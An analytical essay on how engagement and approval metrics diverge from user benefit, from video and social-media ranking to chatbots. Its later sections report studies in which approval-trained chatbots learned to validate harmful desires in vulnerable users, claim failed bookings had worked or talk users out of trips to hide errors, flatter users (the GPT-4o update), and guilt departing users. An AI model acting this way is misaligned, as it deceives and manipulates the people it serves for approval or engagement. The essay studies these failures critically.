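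Retention would have been a better guide than early engagement in cases like these, if the companies had waited long enough to measure it. Few companies wait that long, so reversals might be more common than they seem.

### From retention to benefit

Research on surrogate metrics mostly tests whether short-term use predicts long-term use. Whether long-term use reflects benefit is a separate question, which researchers at Netflix have answered in different ways. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* estimates that showing everyone the most popular titles would cut engagement by 12 percent, but it does not put a precise value on what the recommendations are worth to users.

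*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, which shares several authors with that paper, is less cautious. It treats higher engagement as the key test of whether users are better served, on the grounds that people play a newly recommended title only if they prefer it to doing something else. Yet in the paper's model, a recommendation gives a title a bonus that makes people more likely to choose it. If a film is worth 1 unit less to Ines than going to bed and the bonus is 2, she watches the film, so engagement rises but she is worse off. The paper interprets the bonus as help with searching, which is often reasonable, but we can't tell from viewing figures whether a recommendation helped people or tempted them.

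The table sorts the main faults by type and shows what switching from time spent to retention does about each.

| Fault | Type | Effect of switching to retention |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes when nobody is watching | Regressional | Mostly fixes it |
| Sessions that run too long | Extremal | Helps if people learn to stay away |
| Autoplay that prolongs sessions | Causal | Helps if people learn to stay away |
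| Notifications that prompt visits | Causal | Doesn't fix it |
| Habit | Causal | Doesn't fix it |
| High switching costs | Causal; also adversarial if a team hides the cancel button to meet its own target | Makes it worse, by rewarding it directly |
| Recurring need | Causal (shared cause) | Doesn't fix it |
| Fear of missing out | Causal | Doesn't fix it |
| Misleading surrogates | Causal, or extremal if the new change is unlike earlier ones | Adds it, unless the team waits for the real outcome |

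Return visits are prone to an extremal Goodhart failure that retention mostly avoids. An increase from one visit a week to three may mean that an app has become more useful, but an increase from 30 visits a day to 90 probably doesn't. In the TikTok study mentioned earlier, frequent visits set the more addicted users apart.

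## How do creators and product teams exploit engagement metrics?

Video makers, publishers and a platform's own product teams often have reasons to raise an engagement metric whether or not users benefit. Once they learn which metric determines what gets shown or who gets a bonus, they can change what they make to raise it. The gap between the metric and user benefit then grows because people are working to raise the metric itself.

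### Riding on a metric and being paid for it

Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial failure into two forms. In one, adversarial misalignment, the agent already has its own goal. Suppose a knife seller makes cooking videos and learns that the platform promotes long ones. She puts her sales pitch into her longest videos, so the platform promotes the pitch along with them. The platform doesn't pay her and may not know what she is selling. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, the agent's selection rule is uncorrelated with its goal across all cases but positively correlated with it among the cases the platform selects. Someone who checked a random sample of the catalogue could therefore miss her strategy.

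The cobra effect adds an incentive:

new goal = original goal + the platform's metric.

A cook who only wanted to teach now also wants people to watch for more minutes. In the normal version of this failure, she adds more of something that raises minutes but hardly varied before, such as padding. In the non-causal version, she only selects. For example, she could make a hundred thumbnails for one video and keep whichever gets the most clicks. This selection makes regressional and extremal failure worse.

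### From a ranking to a worse catalogue

Suppose three cooks each have one recipe video, with 6, 4 and 3 minutes of useful instruction. Each useful minute gives a viewer 1 unit of benefit, and each minute of padding takes away half a unit. At first nobody pads, so each video's length in minutes equals its benefit in units, and the platform ranks the longest video first.

| Step | Minutes of the three videos | Video on top | Benefit to its viewer |
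|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pads | 6, 4, 3 | The best recipe | 6 |
| The third cook adds 4 minutes | 6, 4, 7 | The worst recipe | 1 |
| The other two add 4 minutes as well | 10, 8, 7 | The best recipe, padded | 4 |

After the second step the ranking is wrong, and a survey of viewers would probably show this. After the third step the ranking is right again, and minutes and benefit are perfectly correlated. The top video's minutes have risen from 6 to 10, but every video is worse than it was.

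An A/B test would also miss most of this harm. Viewers who get a different ranking still choose from the same padded catalogue, because the cooks make one version of each video for everybody. Even if the platform stops ranking by minutes, the best video it can offer gives 4 units of benefit until somebody edits out the padding.

### YouTube's move from views to watch time

Before 2012, YouTube chose which videos to suggest largely by how many views they would attract. Creators could therefore get their videos suggested by using misleading thumbnails, whether or not people kept watching. In March 2012, YouTube updated its related and recommended videos and gave its partners a report on watch time, according to its *Analytics Engagement Report Available for Download* (2012). YouTube later moved search to watch time too, according to Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views*.

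In a post called *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube explained that it had begun to favour videos that increased a viewer's total time on the site, including time spent on later videos. People immediately clicked less and watched more. Watch time was an improvement on views as a metric, because a thumbnail that brings in viewers who leave at once adds views but almost no watch time.

Some creators responded by shortening their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, while others lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube replied that neither tactic would necessarily help and advised creators to keep making videos their audiences loved. But in the same post, it told them that more watch time meant more revenue. That is the incentive in a cobra effect, since a creator whose viewers would sit through some padding still had a reason to add it.

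By 2019 YouTube was working on another measure, "quality watch time", but had not settled how it would work, according to Fortune (2019).

Sponsors also choose creators by metrics, and in 2026 this affected how YouTube counted views. The Next Web's *YouTube view counts will rise on 24 August* describes a creator who lost a sponsorship to a rival who charged less and had 70,000 views to his 100,000. Each of his views required about 30 seconds of watching, while his rival's were on X, where two seconds is enough. YouTube now counts a view from the first frame, as TikTok and Instagram do. The company said this would reduce confusion and show creators their true exposure. One creator objected that it makes clickbait easier, since sponsors can't tell from the public count whether people kept watching. YouTube kept the stricter count for paying creators and billing advertisers.

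### Facebook's points for interaction

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told product teams to aim for "meaningful social interactions". He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but that the time would be more valuable. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second motive in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually leave.

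Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that under the new metric, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a "significant" comment 30. A comment was significant if it had at least about five different words. Facebook then multiplied the points by 0.5 for interactions between members of the same group and by 0.3 for those between strangers. A stranger's insult of five different words could therefore earn a post 9 points, as many as nine likes with no reduction.

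Facebook chose the weights in just over a month. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also analysed experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, to predict how much more people would post in response. So the weights partly reflected what kept people posting. A researcher who reviewed the method for Metz noted that the document didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

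Comments between friends may well have been a sign of closeness before 2018. But arguments also produce comments, and publishers and political parties know how to start arguments.

### How publishers and parties responded

In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading best. One BuzzFeed post, about things white people are supposedly guilty of saying, had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Posts about animals and self-care had trouble spreading. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform".

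BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 percent in the first half of the year, so Peretti had an interest in blaming the ranking. But Facebook's own analysis partly supported him. According to an internal memo that November, BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks, and the problem extended far beyond BuzzFeed.

Political parties described a similar effect to Facebook's researchers. According to an internal report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from 50 percent negative to 80 percent negative. Spanish parties said they felt "trapped in an inescapable cycle of negative campaigning".

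These are the parties' own accounts, and blaming an algorithm is easier than defending an attack advertisement. Politics was also changing for other reasons, including the conflict over Catalan independence in Spain. Still, Facebook heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India, and the parties had little reason to make their own conduct look worse.

The parties fit adversarial misalignment, because Facebook didn't pay them and they wanted votes all along. Publishers are closer to the cobra effect, since they earned money from the traffic Facebook sent them.

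The change did some of what Facebook wanted, slowing the fall in comments and mostly improving the number of daily users. But in repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen. By early 2019, according to Metz, the ranking team had concluded that optimizing for the metric no longer increased sessions.

### Facebook's repairs and its defence

In early tests, Facebook found that false content spread less when the ranking gave less weight to how many comments and shares a post would collect as people passed it on. It made this change for political and health topics in spring 2020, and a team then proposed extending it. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if it materially reduced "meaningful social interactions", the metric that publishers were exploiting.

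Later in 2020 Facebook planned to stop counting deleted comments and single-character comments. It also cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, having already reduced it from 5 points to 1.5. Lowering the weight had limited the spread of misinformation and toxic posts, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a newsletter summary of the leaked documents. These changes block particular tactics, but a publisher can still provoke arguments that appear calm and are written in full sentences.

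Facebook disputes much of this account. A spokeswoman told Metz that the 2018 change wasn't a "sea change", because the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares. She also said the company had tested several versions before launch. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will exploit any optimization in some way, and that Facebook had a team to find and reduce such abuse. Another spokesman pointed out that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) denied that the company ignored inconvenient research and argued that some proposed fixes do more harm than good.

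Backstrom's point is consistent with Manheim and Garrabrant's view, but it doesn't settle how much exploitation a company should accept. Clegg's point is fair as a general principle, though his reply doesn't discuss the weights.

### A model with quality and clickbait

The economic model in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, by Nicole Immorlica, Meena Jagadeesan and Brendan Lucier, shows how far this kind of competition can go. Each creator chooses how much quality and how many tricks, such as clickbait, to put into one item. In the simplest version,

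engagement = quality + tricks

benefit = α + quality − tricks/t

cost = quality + γ × tricks.

Here α is what users get from an item made with no effort, t is their tolerance for tricks, and γ < 1 is the effort tricks take relative to quality. The platform shows the item with the highest engagement, as long as the user is no worse off than they would be elsewhere. A creator earns 1 unit when a user sees their item.

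The main result is that if all users have the same tolerance and α is positive, engagement ranking leaves them strictly worse off than showing them items at random would. The table shows this for two creators when α and t are both 1 and tricks are free. It assumes that creators don't use tricks that gain them nothing.

| The platform ranks | Average quality shown | Average tricks shown | Engagement | Benefit |
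|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When a platform ranks by engagement, each creator adds tricks until the user is barely willing to stay, so the tricks cancel out the entire benefit of quality. Under random ranking, creators make no effort, but users still get a benefit of 1 from effortless items. Ranking by quality is best, though a real platform can't observe quality directly.

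The result depends on that effortless benefit. If α is zero or negative, users get nothing from either engagement ranking or random ranking. The result also depends on users being alike. With two groups that differ in their tolerance for tricks, engagement ranking is sometimes better for users than random ranking and sometimes worse. An item made for people who dislike tricks also gives some benefit to people who tolerate them better.

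When all users are alike, the average quality that people see falls if tricks take more effort. Creators still need tricks to compete, so they have less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, since creators would no longer waste effort working them out. But higher quality doesn't always mean more benefit to users. In the example above, raising γ from 0 to 0.5 cuts average quality from 0.67 to 0.14, yet average benefit rises slightly, from 0 to 0.08, because some creators stop before using up all of the user's patience.

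Tricks and quality are also positively correlated in the model, because only a good item can contain many tricks without driving users away. The researchers found a weak version of this pattern in the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues. Tweets whose authors seemed angrier had slightly more favourites, with a rank correlation of 0.13 in the ranked feed. But favourites are a doubtful measure of quality, since people also favourite angry posts they agree with.

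The model may be too favorable to engagement ranking because it assumes users know in advance how much they will benefit from an item, whereas clickbait works largely because people can't tell. Real users' net benefit could therefore fall below zero, as Ines's did when she underestimated how moreish the app was.

### Rewriting for an AI's ranking

Language models now let creators rewrite whole catalogues to suit a ranking. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated this for a language model that ranks documents for a query. In each of 20 rounds, they identified the five features, such as length or density of statistics, that best distinguished the top tenth of documents. A second model then rewrote about 29 percent of the other documents, chosen at random, to resemble the top tenth, and a third model judged quality.

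At the start, documents that resembled the winners tended to be better, but this correlation weakened in all six subject areas. For web queries, it fell from 0.20 to 0.10. When the researchers instead used randomly chosen features as targets in three of the areas, the correlation fell much less or not at all, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the decline.

Quality stayed roughly level, which may be partly because the rewriting model was instructed to preserve facts, as human creators are not. The ranking also wasn't based on engagement, and the correlations were small from the start. CHASE is therefore good evidence that repeated imitation can make a ranking less informative, but it provides little evidence about how much viewers of a feed would lose.

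There is even less evidence about AI-generated content made to win engagement. The Next Web reports that AI-generated "slop" news channels already game YouTube's recommendations, but gives no estimate of how much they gain or what viewers lose. AI does make the non-causal cobra effect easier to produce, because a channel that once chose between three versions of a video can now try a thousand and keep the one that happens to get the most engagement.

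### Product teams as agents

A company's leaders can have the same trouble with their own staff. According to Fortune, YouTube used its metrics to decide how to pay people as well as how to build its recommender. A team whose pay depends on a metric can move it in several ways that don't help users:

- *Features.* A team judged on visits may prefer a notification badge to a better search box, because the badge works sooner.
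- *Test windows.* Much of the gain from Pinterest's badges faded with time, so a team that reported early could claim a larger figure. A team can also check a test every week and stop when the result looks good. If it checks a useless feature five times, there is about a one in seven chance that at least one check will be statistically significant, instead of the usual one in twenty.
- *Definitions.* Under the standard rule of 30 minutes of inactivity, Ines made four return visits in her first week. Under a 10-minute rule she made five. A team could report 25 percent more return visits without changing the product at all.

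None of these choices requires falsifying data, and each can have a good reason. A 10-minute limit may describe short videos better, for example, but choosing the limit after seeing which one gives the better result is harder to defend.

### Instagram's goals in court

In August 2026 four American states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, over harm to children. One exhibit was a 2016 email stating that Instagram's overall goal was "teen time spent", according to The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*. In deposition extracts from a New Mexico case, published by Fortune (2026), Zuckerberg agreed that time spent had been a major goal but said the company had focused on other metrics since about 2017.

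Jurors in a Los Angeles trial saw "milestones" that had daily Instagram use rising from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026. Zuckerberg denied that these reflected an effort to maximize scrolling and called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable, the Daily Journal reported. Even if the milestones were only forecasts, a team expected to reach 46 minutes may treat that figure as a target.

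The most direct evidence of a trade-off came from George Volichenko, a former data scientist on Instagram's wellbeing team. Ortutay (2026), in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*, reports his testimony about a prompt that suggests taking a break. His team wanted it on by default for younger teenagers, because few people turn such features on themselves, but didn't get approval. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he said, referring to how long and how often people use Meta's products.

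Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, objected to the focus on one of many features the company had launched and improved. Meta has since made the prompt the default for teenagers, after introducing separate teen accounts in 2024. Meta's lawyer also argued that research shows no clear link between adolescents' use and lower wellbeing.

Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director and consultant at Meta, wrote to its chief product officer about the gap between the amount of harm Meta reported and the amount users described. He later told the court that Meta was "incredible at taking a metric and reducing it". If the metric leaves out much of what teenagers experience, reducing it may not help them much.

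Meta and the states settled before the end of August. The terms include default daily time limits for young users and up to $17 billion in payments over ten years, according to the California Attorney General. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no liability, PPC Land reported. The Los Angeles jury had found Meta and Google negligent in March, and both companies have appealed, according to Scientific American (2026). Lawyers choose the documents used in a trial, so those documents may not represent how most product decisions were made.

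### Exploitation or honest mistake

Manheim and Garrabrant attribute causal failure to mistaken beliefs about cause and effect or to a lack of foresight, whereas adversarial failure requires an agent with different goals. The same decision can therefore count as either, depending on who relies on the metric and what the agent knew.

Facebook's original weights look mostly like an honest causal mistake. The company surveyed people, ran tests and publicly accepted that time spent might fall. It failed to foresee that publishers and political parties would provoke comments on purpose. After the internal memos of 2018 and 2019, ignorance no longer explains why the company kept the weights, though its leaders may have believed that the benefits outweighed the harm.

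The refusal to turn on Instagram's prompt by default is a different case. If Volichenko's account is right, the company's leaders had the information they wanted about use and chose to prioritize it. Nobody misled them, so the team wasn't adversarial towards them. But the company is adversarial towards parents or regulators who take time spent as a sign of benefit, because it has a goal of its own. Jurors in Oakland also saw an internal passage that said Meta sometimes complied with regulators "in the most minimal or literal way possible". Instagram's director of product design said he didn't remember whether he had written it.

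Staff would be more clearly adversarial if they kept evidence from the people who set their goals. Lawyers raised this possibility in Oakland. When asked about employees who had limited how much teen safety data he saw, Mosseri said it was "news to me" (Bell, 2026, *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*).

A team's response to bad news is better evidence of whether it is exploiting a metric than its logs are. Suppose two teams each launch a badge that raises visits by 5 percent. At this point, nobody can tell whether either team is exploiting the metric. A survey then finds that users regret the extra visits. One team withdraws the badge, while the other leaves the survey out of its report.

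A company can also get the second team's results without employing anyone dishonest. Suppose ten managers sincerely disagree about whether longer sessions help people, and the company promotes the three whose products add the most minutes. Those three probably believe in longer sessions. After a few rounds of promotion, most of the senior staff may sincerely believe that longer sessions help people, although nobody has tested this.

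## What do chatbots learn when they are trained on engagement or approval?

A chatbot trained on engagement or approval learns to write replies that keep people talking or get high ratings. These replies are often good, but training rewards the reaction regardless of its cause, so flattery can score as well as a useful answer. A chatbot also writes each reply for the person who will read it, so the metric can influence every word, whereas a video feed can only choose among existing videos.

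### How the signal reaches the chatbot

Suppose Ines asks a chatbot how long to bake a piece of fish. After it answers, she asks what to serve with the fish. It suggests potatoes, and she closes the app to start cooking. The log records whether she wrote back after each reply, asked for a different one, pressed thumbs up or returned the next day, but not how dinner went. A developer can turn any of this recorded behavior into labels.

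The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the latest reply's label from the conversation. If the label is "the user wrote back", the reply about the baking time gets a 1 and the reply about the potatoes gets a 0. Ines left because she had what she needed, but her leaving still counts against the reply.

One way to use the reward model is best-of-N selection, in which the chatbot drafts several replies and the system shows the user the one with the highest score. Suppose one draft in ten ends with a hook, such as a hint at a secret, and the reward model always scores hooks highest. Choosing from four drafts instead of using a single draft raises the share of replies with a hook from 10 percent to 34 percent, without any change to the chatbot. In reinforcement learning, the developer instead adjusts the chatbot to write high-scoring replies more often.

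Engagement can also shape a chatbot after training, when a company A/B tests versions and ships the one people use most. Even a team that never trained on engagement data would be selecting for engagement if it tested ten versions and kept the one with the highest return rate.

### Chai's experiment

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, the company's researchers (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) started with a small language model fine-tuned on novels, because training it on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. For each turn, the system drafted four replies and showed the one that a reward model scored highest.

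They tried several labels taken from users' behaviour. In a 30-day A/B test on new users, they compared three reward models with a version that had none.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

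The label that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Perhaps people ask for a different reply when they are dissatisfied, but they may keep writing for many reasons. The retention gains are relative, so if 10 percent of users had stayed for 30 days without a reward model, 13 percent would have stayed with the best version.

The paper's main result, from tests on groups of 10,000 new users, is that conversations got up to 70 percent longer, which "translates to" a rise of more than 30 percent in retention. The table doesn't support such a direct link, because the version that raised retention by 30 percent made conversations only 17 percent longer.

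Irvine and colleagues didn't measure whether any of this benefited users. They assumed that people who enjoy a chatbot talk to it for longer and come back, which is reasonable for entertainment but less so for someone who relies on a chatbot as a friend. In a 2024 follow-up, *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues accepted that retention may not match what is really of interest, but the measure they added was time spent. On both measures, a system that chose at random among three small models for each reply beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. The system may have been more entertaining, but these measures don't show whether it would give better advice.

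### Training on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot learns when it is trained to win its users' approval. The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all their tests. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers collected conversations and trained the chatbot towards the highest-rated ones and away from the lowest-rated ones.

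| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful desire, such as drug use | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the error | Claim that the booking had worked, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | A pleasant experience soon afterwards | Leave out the risks |
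| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected harmful behaviour, so the results don't show how often it would arise in ordinary conversations.

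At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Many people in therapy would prefer a difficult truth, so the researchers then made only some users "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval. The chatbot received a short description of each user, and the descriptions of gameable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on their chatbot therapist. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the descriptions didn't reveal that the gameable users were gullible.

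Some invented figures show why such a small group can matter. Suppose these are the chances that a reply gets a thumbs-up:

| | Honest reply | Validating reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gameable users (2%) | 50% | 90% |
| Other users (98%) | 70% | 20% |

A chatbot that is honest with everyone gets a thumbs-up for 69.6 percent of its replies, while one that validates everyone gets 21.4 percent. A chatbot that validates only the gameable users scores highest, at 70.4 percent. In an A/B test of this chatbot against the honest one, the company would see approval rise by 0.8 percentage points and might reasonably conclude that it had modestly improved the chatbot.

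### Attempts to prevent manipulation

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. This didn't reduce the harm much, even when the examples made up 75 percent of the data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on public tests for toxic language and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was going away. The tests also failed to detect the chatbot that targeted 2 percent of users, because its scores matched those of the original model.

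The researchers also had another language model read the conversations and remove those with harmful replies before training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one that rated harm from 1 to 5 and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was best in every setting.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had worked. The chatbot then learned to steer people away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Users would soon have discovered that a booking had failed, but they might never notice that the chatbot had talked them out of a trip to hide an error. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the openly harmful replies, but the chatbot learned harmful behaviour from borderline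 ones that got through.

### What simulated users can show

These experiments show that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, even in a model that has had safety training. They can't show how many real people would reward harmful replies, because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward them. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter as long as a small fraction of real users sometimes reward such replies. Some users probably do, since people can approve of a reply before they feel its consequences.

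The conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and harm didn't increase significantly. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what a chatbot would learn from months of contact with the same person.

Williams and colleagues cite work by Wen and others in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) reports the finding in its title, which suggests that a pleasant manner can itself have drawbacks. Neither study shows a deployed chatbot singling out vulnerable users. But feedback from real users helped produce a sycophantic chatbot in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model.

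### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trained its models with a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the replies. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

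Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in its A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable results. It went with the results and launched the new version, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

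OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, the company had seen enough of this behaviour to change the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A larger A/B test of the same kind wouldn't have solved this problem, because the ratings seem to have measured approval accurately. The mistake was to treat approval as evidence of benefit. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even when A/B tests look good.

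OpenAI's account is an early assessment by the company responsible, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up signal from the effects of the other changes. It also doesn't show whether the model treated vulnerable users differently. But even a rare problem would have affected many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put weekly users at 500 million, and 2 percent of that would be 10 million.

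### Return rates and OpenAI's aims since

Engagement also played a part in the decision, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions and tested a handful on users. Four employees said users preferred the replies of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going. So OpenAI seems to have used approval to train the model, and both approval and return rates to choose which version to launch.

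The rollback didn't remove the problem entirely. OpenAI returned to a version from March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described as too sycophantic. The company kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for. It added that less time spent is often a sign that the product worked, and introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But it also said it watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. As with other products, people may also return out of habit or because a need remains unmet.

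The same month, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and which outside experts judged safer for people in distress. Some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. A team could reach that goal by making ChatGPT more useful or more flattering, and no one could tell which from the number of daily users.

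*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that in December 2025 Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". He reportedly thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on these signals and could now benefit from it. Someone who had worked on GPT-4o told the reporters that it had led to a "wow" bump in daily users. According to excerpts from the same Wall Street Journal report, ChatGPT asked users millions of times a day to choose between two replies. Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, so the extra use probably didn't come from greater ability in those subjects.

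When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated could be about 100,000 people. Some of them protested that the newer model was colder. They may have valued GPT-4o's warmth for good reasons, but neither their protests nor their loyalty shows whether it helped or harmed them.

### Approval without engagement, and the reverse

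Approval is a person's judgement of a reply, while engagement is what they do next. Ines might give the reply about baking time a thumbs-up and leave. Someone whose chatbot keeps misunderstanding a question might send ten more increasingly angry messages. Training on approval would reward the first conversation, while training on conversation length would reward the second.

Chai's data show that approval and engagement can be only loosely connected. When Irvine and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which replies would get the top rating of four stars, conversations grew by only about 1 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change. One reason may be that 84 percent of rated replies already had four stars, so the rating barely separated excellent replies from ordinary ones. Models that learned to avoid the lowest ratings lengthened conversations by 9 or 10 percent.

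In the GPT-4o update, approval and engagement rose together. Flattery can raise both, because people enjoy it at the time and may come back. A team therefore can't rule out flattery by requiring a new version to do well on both measures. Approval is closest to momentary satisfaction, and engagement reflects revealed preference. To find out whether people benefited, the team would still have to ask them later, for instance whether they had acted on the chatbot's advice and how that turned out.

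### Messages that precede long conversations

Several features of chatbots' replies are associated with longer conversations, though it is hard to tell which of them prolong the conversation. The clearest examples come from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a March 2026 study of 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Conversations continued more than twice as long after messages of romantic interest. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the mean was about 82, so a minority of very long conversations contained most of the messages.

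The researchers estimated how long conversations continued after a given message by comparing messages at the same relative position, such as halfway through. A message halfway through a 200-message conversation has 100 messages after it, while one halfway through a 20-message conversation has 10. So the result mainly shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations.

The chatbot may still have kept some of these conversations going. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was much more likely to express it within the next three messages, and more likely to imply that it was sentient. If such replies encouraged the user to go further, the user and the chatbot would have been intensifying each other's behaviour. To test this, researchers would have to vary the chatbot's replies at random, which would be hard to do safely with people at risk of delusions.

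Everyone in the study had been harmed, so it can't show whether these messages are less common in the long conversations of people who weren't harmed. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched those of the majority of human raters on 78 percent of a sample. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, but it was ChatGPT's default model for much of the period, so its share of the chats doesn't show that it was more dangerous than other models.

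### Replies to goodbyes

Experiments give stronger evidence about what chatbots do when someone tries to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first measured how often people say goodbye to a chatbot instead of closing the app. Across three sets of conversations, 11.5 to 23.2 percent included a farewell. The share was above half among some of the longest conversations, so a chatbot that tries to stop people from leaving will mostly affect its more engaged users.

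The researchers then tested six popular companion apps, including Chai, Replika and Character.AI. They had GPT-4o play a user who chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye, and repeated this 1,200 times. In 37 percent of cases, the app replied manipulatively, for example by trying to make the user feel guilty for leaving, hinting at something they would miss, or describing physically holding them back. Because the users were simulated and the conversations short, the apps might respond differently to someone they have talked to for months. Many real users are also more attached to their companions. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that De Freitas found in earlier work that about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion.

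In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The absolute change could still be small. If people who get a plain goodbye send an average of 0.25 more messages, 14 times as many is 3.5 messages. But the researchers assigned the replies at random, so they can conclude that the replies caused the difference.

People stayed because they were curious or because they were angry and wanted to object, not because they were enjoying themselves. Curiosity had less effect when people recognised that the chatbot was trying to manipulate them, according to HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026). Manipulative replies also made people more inclined to give up the app and criticise it to others, so the replies might lengthen a session but reduce later retention.

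The tests don't show why the apps reply this way. Their developers may have asked for it, or the models may have imitated people, who often say "leaving already?" to their friends. Training on engagement could also be the cause. One of Chai's labels, for example, counts a reply as good only when the user writes back. With such a label, a plain "good night" after a goodbye will nearly always count as bad, and a guilt-inducing reply will sometimes count as good. A chatbot could therefore learn to make people feel guilty even if no one at the company had thought of it.

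### An adversary without intent

The cook who pads her videos counts as an adversary because she has a goal of her own. A chatbot trained on approval may have no goal apart from what its training rewarded, and "goal" may not be the right word even for that.

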